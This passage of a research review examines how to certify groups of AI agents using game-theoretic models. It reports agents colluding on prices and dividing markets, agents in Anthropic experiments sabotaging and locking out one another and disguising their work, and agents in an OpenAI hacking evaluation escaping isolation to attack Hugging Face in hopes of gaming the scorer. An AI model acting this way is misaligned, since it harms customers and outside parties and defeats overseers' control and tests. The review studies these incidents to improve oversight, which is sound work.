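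In the server example, any of the three firms could make such a change without telling the others. Even a routine upgrade can matter, because cooperation varies so much between versions of a model. A certificate for the group would therefore need a contract requiring each firm to report changes to its agent.

### How much weight Chen's results can bear

Chen is the sole author and describes the game as deliberately simple, with three agents, no communication, and dropping out as the only loss. Five of the seven models are small or older, and Chen used only one model, in 17 contexts, to test the effect of naming a target. Each population contains copies of a single model, so the results do not show what happens in mixed groups. Chen therefore recommends repeating the procedure for each deployment rather than relying on the benchmark's numbers.

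A simulated market closer to the purchasing example independently supports the broader finding that a rule's effect depends on the agents. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) had four buyers and four sellers trade under five sets of rules, with the same values and costs each time. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade in a call market, which collects sealed bids and offers and then matches them, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

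The best trading rules again depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the gains in the call market and 35.2% in a continuous auction, where agents arrived one at a time and could accept a standing offer or post their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4% in the continuous auction and 33.2% in pairwise bargaining. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them, so a firm that certified a market only for its efficiency could overlook a very unequal result.

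### Many scenarios, with rules added as text

Chen studied one game closely. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and screened them for quality. Every scenario is a one-shot game between two players with two options each. The same model advises each side separately, and the researchers combine its two choices.

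The models chose what was best for the two sides together 61% of the time. The rate was 47% in the prisoner's dilemma and 80% in simple coordination games. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% overall, and Qwen3 30B scored 33%. For these scores, each model played a copy of itself. Pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average. In a version of the coordination scenarios that stated the payoffs, shuffling the options lowered the score by 10.5 points, so some of the apparent coordination came from picking whichever option was listed first.

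Cobben and colleagues then added five kinds of intervention to the scenarios: messages between the players, binding contracts, penalties, side payments, and a mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. In tests on six models, every intervention improved the average score, which started at 62%. Contracts added 3 points and the mediator added 31.

Some interventions backfired in particular games. In Chicken, two players head towards a collision, and each wants the other to swerve. Contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. A certifier who saw only the average improvement might approve a contract rule for a deployment where it would cause more crashes.

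The benchmark covers many more situations than Chen's, but it is a weaker test of rules because its interventions were text added to a prompt, whereas Chen's rules removed agents from the game. A model could also do well with the mediator just by following its recommendation. The models mentioned being tested in only 0.34% of the reasoning records the researchers checked, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

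When the researchers repeated their runs to check that the scores were stable, they had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro, the model Chen had studied in most depth, because its provider had withdrawn it. A certificate for a population that included this model would have needed renewing even if the firms involved had changed nothing.

### Predicting the cases nobody has tested

Neither Chen nor Cobben et al. fitted a behavioural model to their results. Such a model could help because direct tests can cover only a small share of possible contexts and populations. If Chen's three agents shared 100 units instead of 12, there would be 88,400 contexts, and with five agents there would be more than 4.6 million. Chen's seven models could form 84 different groups of three, but Chen tested only the seven in which all three agents used the same model.

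*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides some evidence that predictions can carry over to new games. Three language models played a public goods game, a game of shared risk and a game about a shared resource. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated how much it valued its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment, along with its precision and how far ahead it planned. The estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others.

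Standard preference tests, which ask a model to divide money or choose between fixed options, were less useful. The three models valued their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in those tests, but gave their partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. A certifier would therefore do better to fit a behavioural model to agents' play in games than to rely on such tests. But the partners in these games followed scripts that the prompt disclosed, so the study does not show how well the method would predict the behaviour of a group of adaptive agents.

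The best model of an agent's behaviour may also be much simpler than those developed for people. In the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues ran, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly its equal share in every round in 99.7% of cases, whatever the level of risk, even when there was nothing to lose. The rule "contribute an equal share" predicts this behaviour almost perfectly. A model in which contributions respond to the expected payoff would wrongly predict that they change as the risk rises.

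Simple rules can also partly predict how mixed groups will do. When a group was one round of equal payments short of the target, Qwen3-235B paid nothing in the last round 92% of the time. If the group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent were always in that position, we would expect it to succeed in two or three of 30 games. It succeeded in 11, so the rules correctly predict a sharp fall in successes but overestimate its size.

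Chen's data would allow a more demanding test. A researcher could fit a model to some of the 228 contexts and predict the losses in the rest, then use the behaviour of groups of identical agents to predict that of mixed groups. The researcher should compare these predictions with a simple alternative, such as copying the result from the most similar context already tested. If the behavioural model does no better, the certifier should spend the money on running more games.

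## Does behaviour in test games match what agents do at work?

A model fitted to test games helps a certifier only if agents behave at work much as they do in the games. In most of the games so far, the prompt states the payoffs and the agent chooses from a short list of actions. An agent at work often has to guess the payoffs, and it can find actions that nobody listed.

### Sellers that avoid price wars

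A simulated market resembles real work more closely than a payoff table does. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two pricing agents sell competing products for 300 periods. Each agent received its unit cost, recent prices, and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand depended on price or that their rival was an AI, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

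The main experiment ran GPT-4 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other added that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than a competitor. The profits below follow from the experiment's demand formula, with a unit cost of 1.

| Prices | Profit per period |
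|---|---|
| Both firms charge 1.47, the one-period Nash equilibrium | 22.3 each |
| Both charge 1.92, as a monopolist owning both would | 33.7 each |
| One charges 1.66 and the other 1.92 | 41.2 and 20.1 |

Under both prompts, the agents settled on prices above the equilibrium. The profitability prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to combined profits close to a monopolist's.

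By contrast, the simplest behavioural models predict that prices will fall. Suppose a level-k player treats each period as a separate game and a level-0 rival charges 1.92. The player charges 1.66 at level 1, 1.55 at level 2 and 1.51 at level 3. A player that learns by choosing the price that would have done best against the rival's past prices also moves down towards the equilibrium price of 1.47. Both models leave out the rival's reaction. An agent that undercuts gains about 7 in one period, but it loses about 11 in every later period in which both firms charge the equilibrium price.

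Reciprocity predicts the agents' behaviour better. Fish and colleagues found that agents lowered their prices after a rival's cut and raised them after a rival's increase, and that the response faded over several periods. Affonso found reciprocity in most models' play in matrix games, so it does seem to extend from those games to the richer setting of pricing.

The researchers also tested whether the agents' written worries about price wars affected their prices. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agent's stated reasons alone, because the researchers changed the text and saw the price move. These worries probably explain the agents' prices only in part, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned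 a price war.

Prices also stayed high when the firms used different pricing agents, and with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The market was a simulation with a fixed demand formula, but the question is practical. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have recently adopted generative AI for pricing.

### Bans and penalties

Sellers can also collude by dividing up products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents do this in Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and the total supply determines the price.

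Suppose two firms can each make two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity of it they produce. If they compete in both products, each firm earns 32 per round. If each makes only one, and a different one from the other firm, each earns 36. A firm that then enters the other's market earns 45 per round until the other responds, so dividing the market is like cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

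Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used such a market to compare three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second had a written ban in the prompt. In the third, a public document listed the penalties for collusion and the ways to regain good standing, and software applied them when market results showed signs of coordination. The software never altered the agents' decisions directly. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, with three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

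Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% (five runs) with enforced penalties. The average score on the researchers' collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. A written ban alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of both results. In the example, dividing the market earns 36 per round and competing earns 32, so a penalty of more than 4 per round makes dividing less profitable than competing. A sentence in the prompt doesn't change these payoffs. But the two prompts in the pricing experiment didn't change the payoffs either, and they led to different prices. A certifier therefore can't assume that a prompt's wording is harmless just because a written ban failed.

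The main measures of collusion were how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market became. Agents might learn to avoid the patterns that trigger a penalty and still keep prices high. A certifier should therefore also check what customers pay.

### When agents' tasks conflict

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers both games and tasks that look more like office work. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they could talk privately, they started colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, so a deployment rule that banned only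 private messages would not have stopped the price matching.

In a second experiment, three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Agents from every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

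Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were the worst at settling this conflict. In Affonso's matrix games, Opus 4.6 cooperated more than any other model, and Sonnet 4.6 was close behind, so a certifier who ranked models by cooperation in those games would have expected these two to be among the most peaceful.

The game results give a better forecast when examined in more detail, because Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection. If two players with its rates of reciprocity each believe that the other has just defected, each cooperates with probability 4.5% in the next round and only 18% in the fifth. Agents that mistake a colleague's work for sabotage are in a similar position. However, the calculation treats the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the agents in this case had instructions that could not all be carried out.

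A two-option game leaves out the actions that ended many of the conflicts. Agents wrote apologies, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their assignments. Such a game would also leave out how the agent working in Rust had looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

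Some failures looked alike in games and at work. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, even though they could communicate. When agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, they flooded it. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and 117 jobs were accepted.

All of this happened in environments that Anthropic built. The company writes that a real deployment inspired the software conflict, but it does not report how often such conflicts occur in deployment.

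### An evaluation that turned into an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and had intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

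The agents' incentives came from the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no legitimate solution. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had got them. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.

That belief matched the published description of the test, but OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the attack could not improve anyone's score. A certifier who had drawn up a payoff table from the real scoring rules would have predicted no attack. Before using any behavioural model, a certifier needs to know what game the agents think they are playing.

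METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The motives it found included an interest in the scorer (97 agents), an interest in solutions or other agents' records (89), an instruction from another agent (25) and a wish to help other agents (21). An agent could have several motives. METR used AI agents for this analysis and did not have time to check the classifications closely.

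### Giving up a task to help the group

Some agents risked their own task so that others could learn something, for example by running experiments that could destroy the program they needed to finish their work. Other agents recruited them, often choosing those with little time left. In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) presented these cases as self-sacrifice.

In economic terms, the results were a public good, because any agent that read the board could use them. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing its own task and will fail if it runs the experiment. The result would raise the chance of success by b for each of n other agents, and the agent gives each of them a weight w compared with itself. It should volunteer if

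w × n × b > p.

If 300 other agents would each gain one percentage point, an agent with a 2% chance of passing volunteers when w is above 0.7%, while an agent with a 50% chance volunteers only when w is above 17%. If an agent has almost no chance of passing, its volunteering is therefore weak evidence of how much it values the others.

Most of the cases METR describes are of this kind, since the agents had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, and others pressed it to go ahead. It then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had invented one of the experiments, removed its own version shortly before submitting because the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. These agents seem to have considered what they could lose by helping, as models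 of social preferences assume.

METR did not notice agents free-riding on the others' work, although a purely selfish player would have done so. i24NEWS cites Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, who suggests three possible reasons for the agents' sacrifices: a trained tendency to give in to persuasion, examples of solidarity in the training text, and training that rewards group success. A tester could separate the first reason from the other two by running the same experiment with and without pressure from other agents. METR reports one researcher's comment that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but it did not investigate this.

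An agent that shares freely would do well in a public goods game, but in this case the same behaviour helped hundreds of agents attack an outside company. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes this as a general difficulty, because developers want agents to cooperate without colluding.

### Was there a tipping point?

For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share then rose to about 92% in roughly 13 hours. This looks like a bank run, where each withdrawal gives the remaining customers more reason to withdraw. If each agent that joined gave the others more reason to join, participation could have passed a tipping point and then spread by itself.

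Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, argues against this explanation. A mean-field game describes a large population in which each player responds to the population as a whole instead of to particular individuals. Graber's basic version assumes the following:

- The agents differ only in when they arrive and how much time they have.
- They share a belief π (pi), the probability that the scorer checks how they got their answers.
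- Joining is irreversible, and an agent that joins expects to be shut down and score nothing at a rate η (eta).
- An agent that joins may find a way to make its own answer acceptable, at a rate ψ (psi). It may also help to find a method that works for everyone, and C stands for the value it puts on that. C grows with the number of agents on the board.

If the scorer checks, the agent will fail unless somebody finds such a method, so it has something to gain by joining. If the scorer does not check, the agent will pass anyway, and a shutdown would cost it that pass. At any given moment, the gain is larger than the risk if

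π(ψ + C) > (1 − π)η.

With C at its highest value, no agent ever joins if π is at or below the threshold

π** = η / (η + ψ + C).

With invented values of 1 for η and 0.5 for both ψ and C, the threshold is 0.5. If OpenAI had made the agents' records harder to alter, and ψ and C had both fallen to 0.1, the threshold would have risen to 0.83. If nobody can alter the records, alone or together, agents have no reason to join at any belief short of certainty. Graber recommends protecting the records because this works whatever the agents' motives are. Convincing the agents that nobody checks would also remove their incentive to join, but it would defeat the purpose of the test.

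In this version, over the relevant range, each agent that joins gives the others more reason to wait, because it becomes more likely that somebody will soon find a method everyone can use. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. A bank run requires strategic complements, meaning that each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw.

Graber then compared the model with METR's data on 1,206 agents, 684 of which have a recorded attack start time. A later version of the model lets agents differ in their beliefs about the scorer and uses the recorded times of six public discoveries. The last column shows that version's results at the settings that best match the early share, the total and the timing together.

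| Feature | Record | Basic version | Differing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ever joined | 57% | 54% | 56–58% |
| Share taking part during the 32 hours | 22% | No stable minority | 21–23% |
| Time on 11 July when the share reached half | 09:30 | 09:30 | 10:30–11:30 |
| Share taking part late on | 92% | 71% | 76–80% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 77–150 |
| Median time budget of those who joined, relative to the rest | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.2–2.4 times |

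The basic version gets the timing right but has too many agents join at once, because they all hold the same belief and see the same news. When beliefs differ, the agents most convinced that the scorer checks join early and form the stable minority. Each later discovery makes joining worthwhile for less convinced agents, so participation rises in steps.

The typical error on cumulative participation was 0.054 for the basic version and 0.020 for the best version with differing beliefs. A plain S-shaped curve, with no theory of behaviour, had an error of 0.043. Graber also tried a version in which agents did not know when discoveries would come and did not influence one another. It still matched five of the six features, with an error of 0.021. So a sudden rise in participation is not enough to show that agents were copying each other.

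These numbers make the fit look like stronger evidence than it is. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs, and Graber chose their distribution to match the same incident that the model explains. Only 21 of 1,296 combinations of settings beat the S-shaped curve, and no version matches all six features. The model also takes the discoveries as given, so it doesn't explain how a small group of coordinating agents and their helpers produced them.

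The agents held very different beliefs even though most ran on one model, possibly because they had different tasks, budgets and histories. Teo found that copies of a model make very similar choices, but those copies had identical prompts. A population's variety may therefore depend on its work as well as its models, and a short test with identical prompts would not show this.

Graber also proposes checking whether agents that received an assignment from a coordinator joined earlier than similar agents that did not, but the published data do not show who received assignments. A certifier could run a more direct experiment in a sandbox by telling some agents that 20% of the others have joined a forbidden project and telling the rest that 80% have, while giving both groups the same information about what the project has achieved. If there is a tipping point, the agents told 80% should join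 more often. If agents respond mainly to discoveries, changing the reported achievements should affect joining more than changing the reported share.

### Predicting work from games

A direct test would use a model's behaviour in games to forecast its conduct in a real deployment, then check the forecast. None of the studies above does this. Abels and colleagues predicted choices in one game from choices in another, Anthropic did not compare its models' play in games with their conduct in the software conflict, and Graber fitted the mean-field model to the incident itself.

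Nobody outside OpenAI can now run such a test on the main model in the Hugging Face incident. METR could not query the model, and OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted it. Researchers could test GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

The comparison between Affonso's games and Anthropic's software conflict is suggestive, but it rests on only two models. Even with five models, a correlation between game scores and conduct at work would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 25 models, as in Affonso's study, a correlation of 0.40 would be enough. Researchers would need to fix their forecasts of conduct at work before seeing any results from it. They should also check whether game scores predict that conduct better than a short trial of the work itself, which a certifier could run instead.

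## Do the fitted numbers measure what they claim to?

A forecast from a behavioural model depends on fitted numbers, such as λ for precision or τ for steps of reasoning. Fitting software will usually return a value even if half the answers are missing or the payoffs belong to a different game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found both faults in their own work. Their audit corrects its own first release, in which they had presented λ as a measure of strategic sophistication.

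### Moves that no model made

The data come from 1,855 games among seven models. The models played a bluffing game, a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with messages, two word games and a sealed-bid auction. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Reasoning models often used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty or unfinished answer. The software that read the answers then entered a fixed move without reporting an error. Kimi K2 was the worst affected.

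| Game | Move the software entered | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Claim 1, the lowest number | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% |
| Auction | The equilibrium bid | 88.8% |

These false moves made Kimi K2 seem to time its defections cleverly in the prisoner's dilemma, where the first release gave it a λ of 1.10, and to bid perfectly in the auction. They also inflated other models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points, because those models were credited with beating an opponent that never answered. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 90% to 76% in the original records, but stayed between 89% and 95% among real answers.

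The first release had also reported that models good at judging a partner's confidence were bad at the bluffing game, with a correlation of −0.95. Only four models had enough real answers in both games to check this. Among those four, the correlation was −0.36, and no correlation among so few models could have been statistically significant. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the claim.

### The equilibrium of another game

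In the bluffing game, each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Players also decide how high a claim must be for them to challenge it. If a challenge exposes a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the claim was honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2.

With the payoffs the models faced, players who draw 3 or less bluff two-thirds of the time in equilibrium. The first release gave this rate as 34%, which was calculated from different payoffs, and stated that the models had come within 4% of that figure.

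Readers can check this by hand. A challenger is indifferent when the chance p of a bluff satisfies 4p = 2(1 − p), so p = 1/3. In the equilibrium, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A player makes a false claim of 6 with probability 1/12 and an honest one with probability 1/6, so one-third of such claims are bluffs, as required. Among players with low numbers, those with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and those with a 3 never do, so the bluffing rate is two-thirds.

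The models seemed to approach a bluffing rate of 34% partly because the false entries were claims of 1, which never count as bluffs. In the last two rounds, these entries lowered the recorded rate to 34%, from 52% among real answers. The theory and the data matched closely because each contained an error.

### A constant that predicts as well as the theory

Pechon-Elkins and Chun then tested several models of the decision to bluff with a low number. They fitted each on 70% of the games and scored it on the rest. The simplest was a constant, the rate at which the AI model in question had bluffed before. The table shows the average log-likelihood per decision for the five AI models with usable data. Scores closer to zero are better, and always predicting a 50% chance of bluffing scores −0.693.

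| Model | Bluff rate | Model's own past rate | Equilibrium rate of 2/3 | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 |

The constant did as well as or better than every alternative. The equilibrium rate did as well only for models that happened to bluff about two-thirds of the time, and even those models bluffed with the wrong numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with 50% of its 1s and 88% of its 3s, while the equilibrium requires bluffing with every 1 and no 3s.

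Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) mostly did no better than a coin flip, but this was not a fair test of the theory because the corrected paper still fits λ with the wrong payoffs from the first release. The result counts against QRE combined with those payoffs. Nobody has yet tested QRE on these data with the right ones.

The fitted values of λ are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini has the highest λ of the five, 1.11, when the fit covers its choice among all six claims, but a λ of about 0 when the fit covers only whether it bluffs with a low number. In the prisoner's dilemma, all six models with usable data cooperated between 85% and 99.5% of the time, yet their fitted λ is essentially 0, the value for random choice. This happens because the formula never gives the option with the lower assumed payoff more than a 50% chance, so if a model steadily picks that option, the best fit is a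 λ of 0. A certifier who looked only at λ would therefore mistake a very consistent cooperator for a model that chooses at random.

### Units and temperature

Even a sound fit gives a λ that depends on the units of the payoffs. Suppose an agent cooperates 27% of the time when defecting would gain it 2 points. If the tester writes every payoff ten times larger and the agent behaves as before, the fitted λ is ten times smaller:

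gain of 2 points: λ = ln(73/27) / 2 = 0.50

gain of 20 points: λ = ln(73/27) / 20 = 0.05

A purchasing agent tested in dollars would therefore seem a hundred times more precise than the same agent tested in cents. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also report λ multiplied by the typical range of payoffs, which cancels the units. This product still isn't comparable across different games, because a range of 10 points can come from one terrible option or from several evenly spaced ones.

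Sampling temperature causes a similar problem. A language model gives each possible next token a score z and picks it with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. This is the logit formula again, with 1/T in place of λ. If a model's scores for two actions rise in proportion to their payoffs, halving the temperature doubles the fitted λ. In the example, λ would rise from 0.5 to 1 and cooperation would fall from 27% to 12%, although the model had not changed.

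That calculation applies to a model that answers immediately. If the model reasons first, temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and its effect on the final choice is harder to predict. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. Its bluff rate varied between 50% and 65% with no clear trend, but ten games at each temperature were too few to show whether temperature affects the rate.

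### The same rules in other words

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also described the bluffing game in three ways, and each of two models played ten games against itself under each description.

| Description | GPT-4o mini bluffs | Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Story about claims and challenges | 8% | 59% |
| Formal description of the rules | 67% | 59% |
| Payoffs only | 65% | 58% |

A certifier who used only the story would report that GPT-4o mini hardly ever bluffs. The cause is uncertain, because the descriptions differed in two other ways. Only the story used the word "bluff", and only the other two descriptions showed the range of permitted claims again for each number drawn. The first release reported no bluffing at all in the reworded games because the analysis read the moves from a field that those records lacked and treated the missing data as zeros.

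### Depth of reasoning in 13 games

Jia, Yuan and colleagues draw much stronger conclusions from fitted numbers in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*. They tested 22 models in 13 games, 30 times each, and fitted a truncated form of quantal response equilibrium, which adds noise to the cognitive hierarchy. A level-k player chooses with precision γk, where γ (gamma) is fitted alongside τ.

They argue that a score for reaching equilibrium cannot show why a model missed it, and that γ accounts for the noise so that τ measures depth of reasoning. They compared each fit with random choice, and had researchers classify the leading models' written reasoning without knowing which model had produced it. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ranked highest overall.

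| Model | Competitive game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination with uncertain payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 4.23 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 4.23 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

If τ measured a model's depth of reasoning, it should not vary this much. In the prisoner's dilemma, Granite, with 3 billion parameters, has the highest score of all 22 models, and o1 is near the bottom. Jia and colleagues attribute such variation to context and to each model's style of reasoning. They may be right, but if so, τ does not measure depth separately from context.

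Several of these games cannot measure depth. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone above level 0 should defect, so τ is little more than a rescaled defection rate. o1's fitted τ of 0.14 corresponds to cooperating about 43% of the time, and o3-mini's 3.35 to about 2%. An agent that cooperates on purpose would therefore get a low depth score.

The coordination game has a similar flaw. Players do not know which of two payoff tables applies. In one, the first row pays 10 or 5 and the second pays 7 or 3. In the other, the first row pays 8 or 6 and the second pays 5 or 2. The first row is better in both tables, whatever the partner does, so players need only one step of reasoning to choose it, and the game cannot show whether they reason four steps deep. Zhang and Sarkar make the general point that such studies do not check whether each depth of reasoning leads to a different action.

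The written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In the competitive game, where o1 has its highest score, it wrote, "I select the row that maximizes our minimum payoff." This rule, called maximin, guards against the worst case. It can be sensible, but it does not require working out what the opponent thinks, which is what τ is supposed to measure.

The second parameter, γ, raises the problem of units again. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), lists payoffs roughly twice as large in the high-stakes competitive game as in the basic one. From the basic game to the high-stakes one, γ fell from 1.49 to 0.60 for GPT-4o and from 1.48 to 0.60 for o3-mini. Jia and colleagues warn that γ can depend on scale, and they rely on τ instead, but τ also changed, rising from 1.5 to 1.9 for GPT-4o and from 1.3 to 2.1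 for o3-mini.

In many cases the fitted γ is 0.000. The model then predicts random choice at every level, so τ has no effect on the predictions and cannot be estimated from the data. GLM-4 has a γ of 0.000 in 12 of the 13 games, yet the paper lists a τ for each, ranging from 0.17 to 1.49.

Jia and colleagues also gave the models personas and reported, for example, that GPT-4o reasoned more deeply when given a female persona. The earlier version lists 22 persona effects for each of 22 models, or 484 in all. About 30 are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 24. Some of the effects may be real, but the tables do not show which.

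Pechon-Elkins and Chun also object that Jia and colleagues did not compare their fits with a constant rate for each model, or check for answers that software had filled in. The apparent differences in reasoning could therefore just be different habits or faulty records. The study by Jia and colleagues does show that the models choose very differently from game to game, and a certifier can use this without accepting τ as a measure of depth.

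### Recalling a famous answer

A model that has learned the answer to a famous game from its training text would look extremely precise or deep in that game, but the fitted number would poorly predict how it plays in an unfamiliar market. Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies from 2026 that found signs of such memorisation. Nie and colleagues replaced named games with randomly generated payoff tables, and performance dropped sharply. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of known games, and models kept playing the textbook strategy after it had stopped being the equilibrium.

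Recall does not explain all of the models' results. Zhang and Sarkar altered the 11–20 game so that players ask for between 50 and 70 and get the largest bonus for undercutting the other player by exactly 2. The published answer does not work in this version, yet the models could still follow many steps of reasoning when told the opponent's level.

In May 2026, Teo turned the recall problem into a general theory. In this theory, people's choices are the classical solution plus a deviation, δ, which arises because people cannot do the full calculation. A language model has read the worked solutions to famous games and reproduces them without needing to do the calculation, so its δ in those games should be close to zero. In unfamiliar games it will deviate, but differently from people. If Teo is right, a certifier could forecast play in famous games from theory alone, and parameters fitted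 to people would be useless for AI agents.

Some evidence fits the claim that models play closer to the classical solution than people do. Models guess lower than people in the beauty contest, and several reasoning models almost always defect in one-shot dilemmas. But Teo's own survey lists a 65% cooperation rate for GPT-3.5 in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is further from the classical solution of 0% than people's 37%. Teo allows level-k or quantal response equilibrium as the classical baseline where Nash equilibrium is implausible, but neither predicts more than 50% cooperation in this game for selfish players.

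Teo might answer that a prompt can invite a model to imitate human kindness, and Teo does not count such cases as evidence against the theory. However, most of the models that answered directly in Li and Shirado's study cooperated almost every time without such an invitation.

The deviations are also systematic. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos) analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own as with a copy of themselves. Under the classical solution to a one-shot dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate.

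One of Teo's proposed tests of the theory is to present a game in at least five wordings. People's deviation should stay stable across them, while that of a model that retrieves text should change. In the bluffing game, which had only three wordings, GPT-4o mini's play changed with the wording and Claude Haiku 4.5's did not. That game was new, so it doesn't test Teo's claim about famous games, but the result suggests that no single account of how language models play will cover all of them. Recall is better treated as a risk to check for in each game than as a general law.

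### Minimum checks for a fitted parameter

A certifier who receives a λ, a τ or any similar number should ask the tester for at least the following:

1. **The raw answers.** The tester should report how many recorded moves match what the model wrote, and should never fill in a missing one. Pechon-Elkins and Chun kept a model's ratings for a game if at least half its moves were valid. A certifier should be stricter, because the missing answers may come from the hardest decisions.
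2. **A solution of the game as played.** The payoffs in the prompt, the software and the fitted formula must agree, and so must what the agent knows about the number of rounds.
3. **A comparison with a constant.** The fitted model should predict unseen games better than the agent's own past rate does. All rounds of one game should stay on the same side of the split, since they are not independent.
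4. **Units and settings.** The report should give the payoff range, temperature, token limit and exact model version.
5. **Several wordings.** Five is a reasonable minimum, and the report should show the spread as well as the average.
6. **A version in which the textbook answer is wrong.** If the agent still gives that answer, the parameter reflects recall.
7. **Evidence that the data can determine the parameter.** The tester can simulate players with a known λ or τ and see whether the fit recovers it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's method passed this test for values of λ above zero, even though its payoffs were wrong, because the simulated players used the same wrong payoffs. This check therefore cannot replace the second one.

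## Which assumptions about players fail for software agents?

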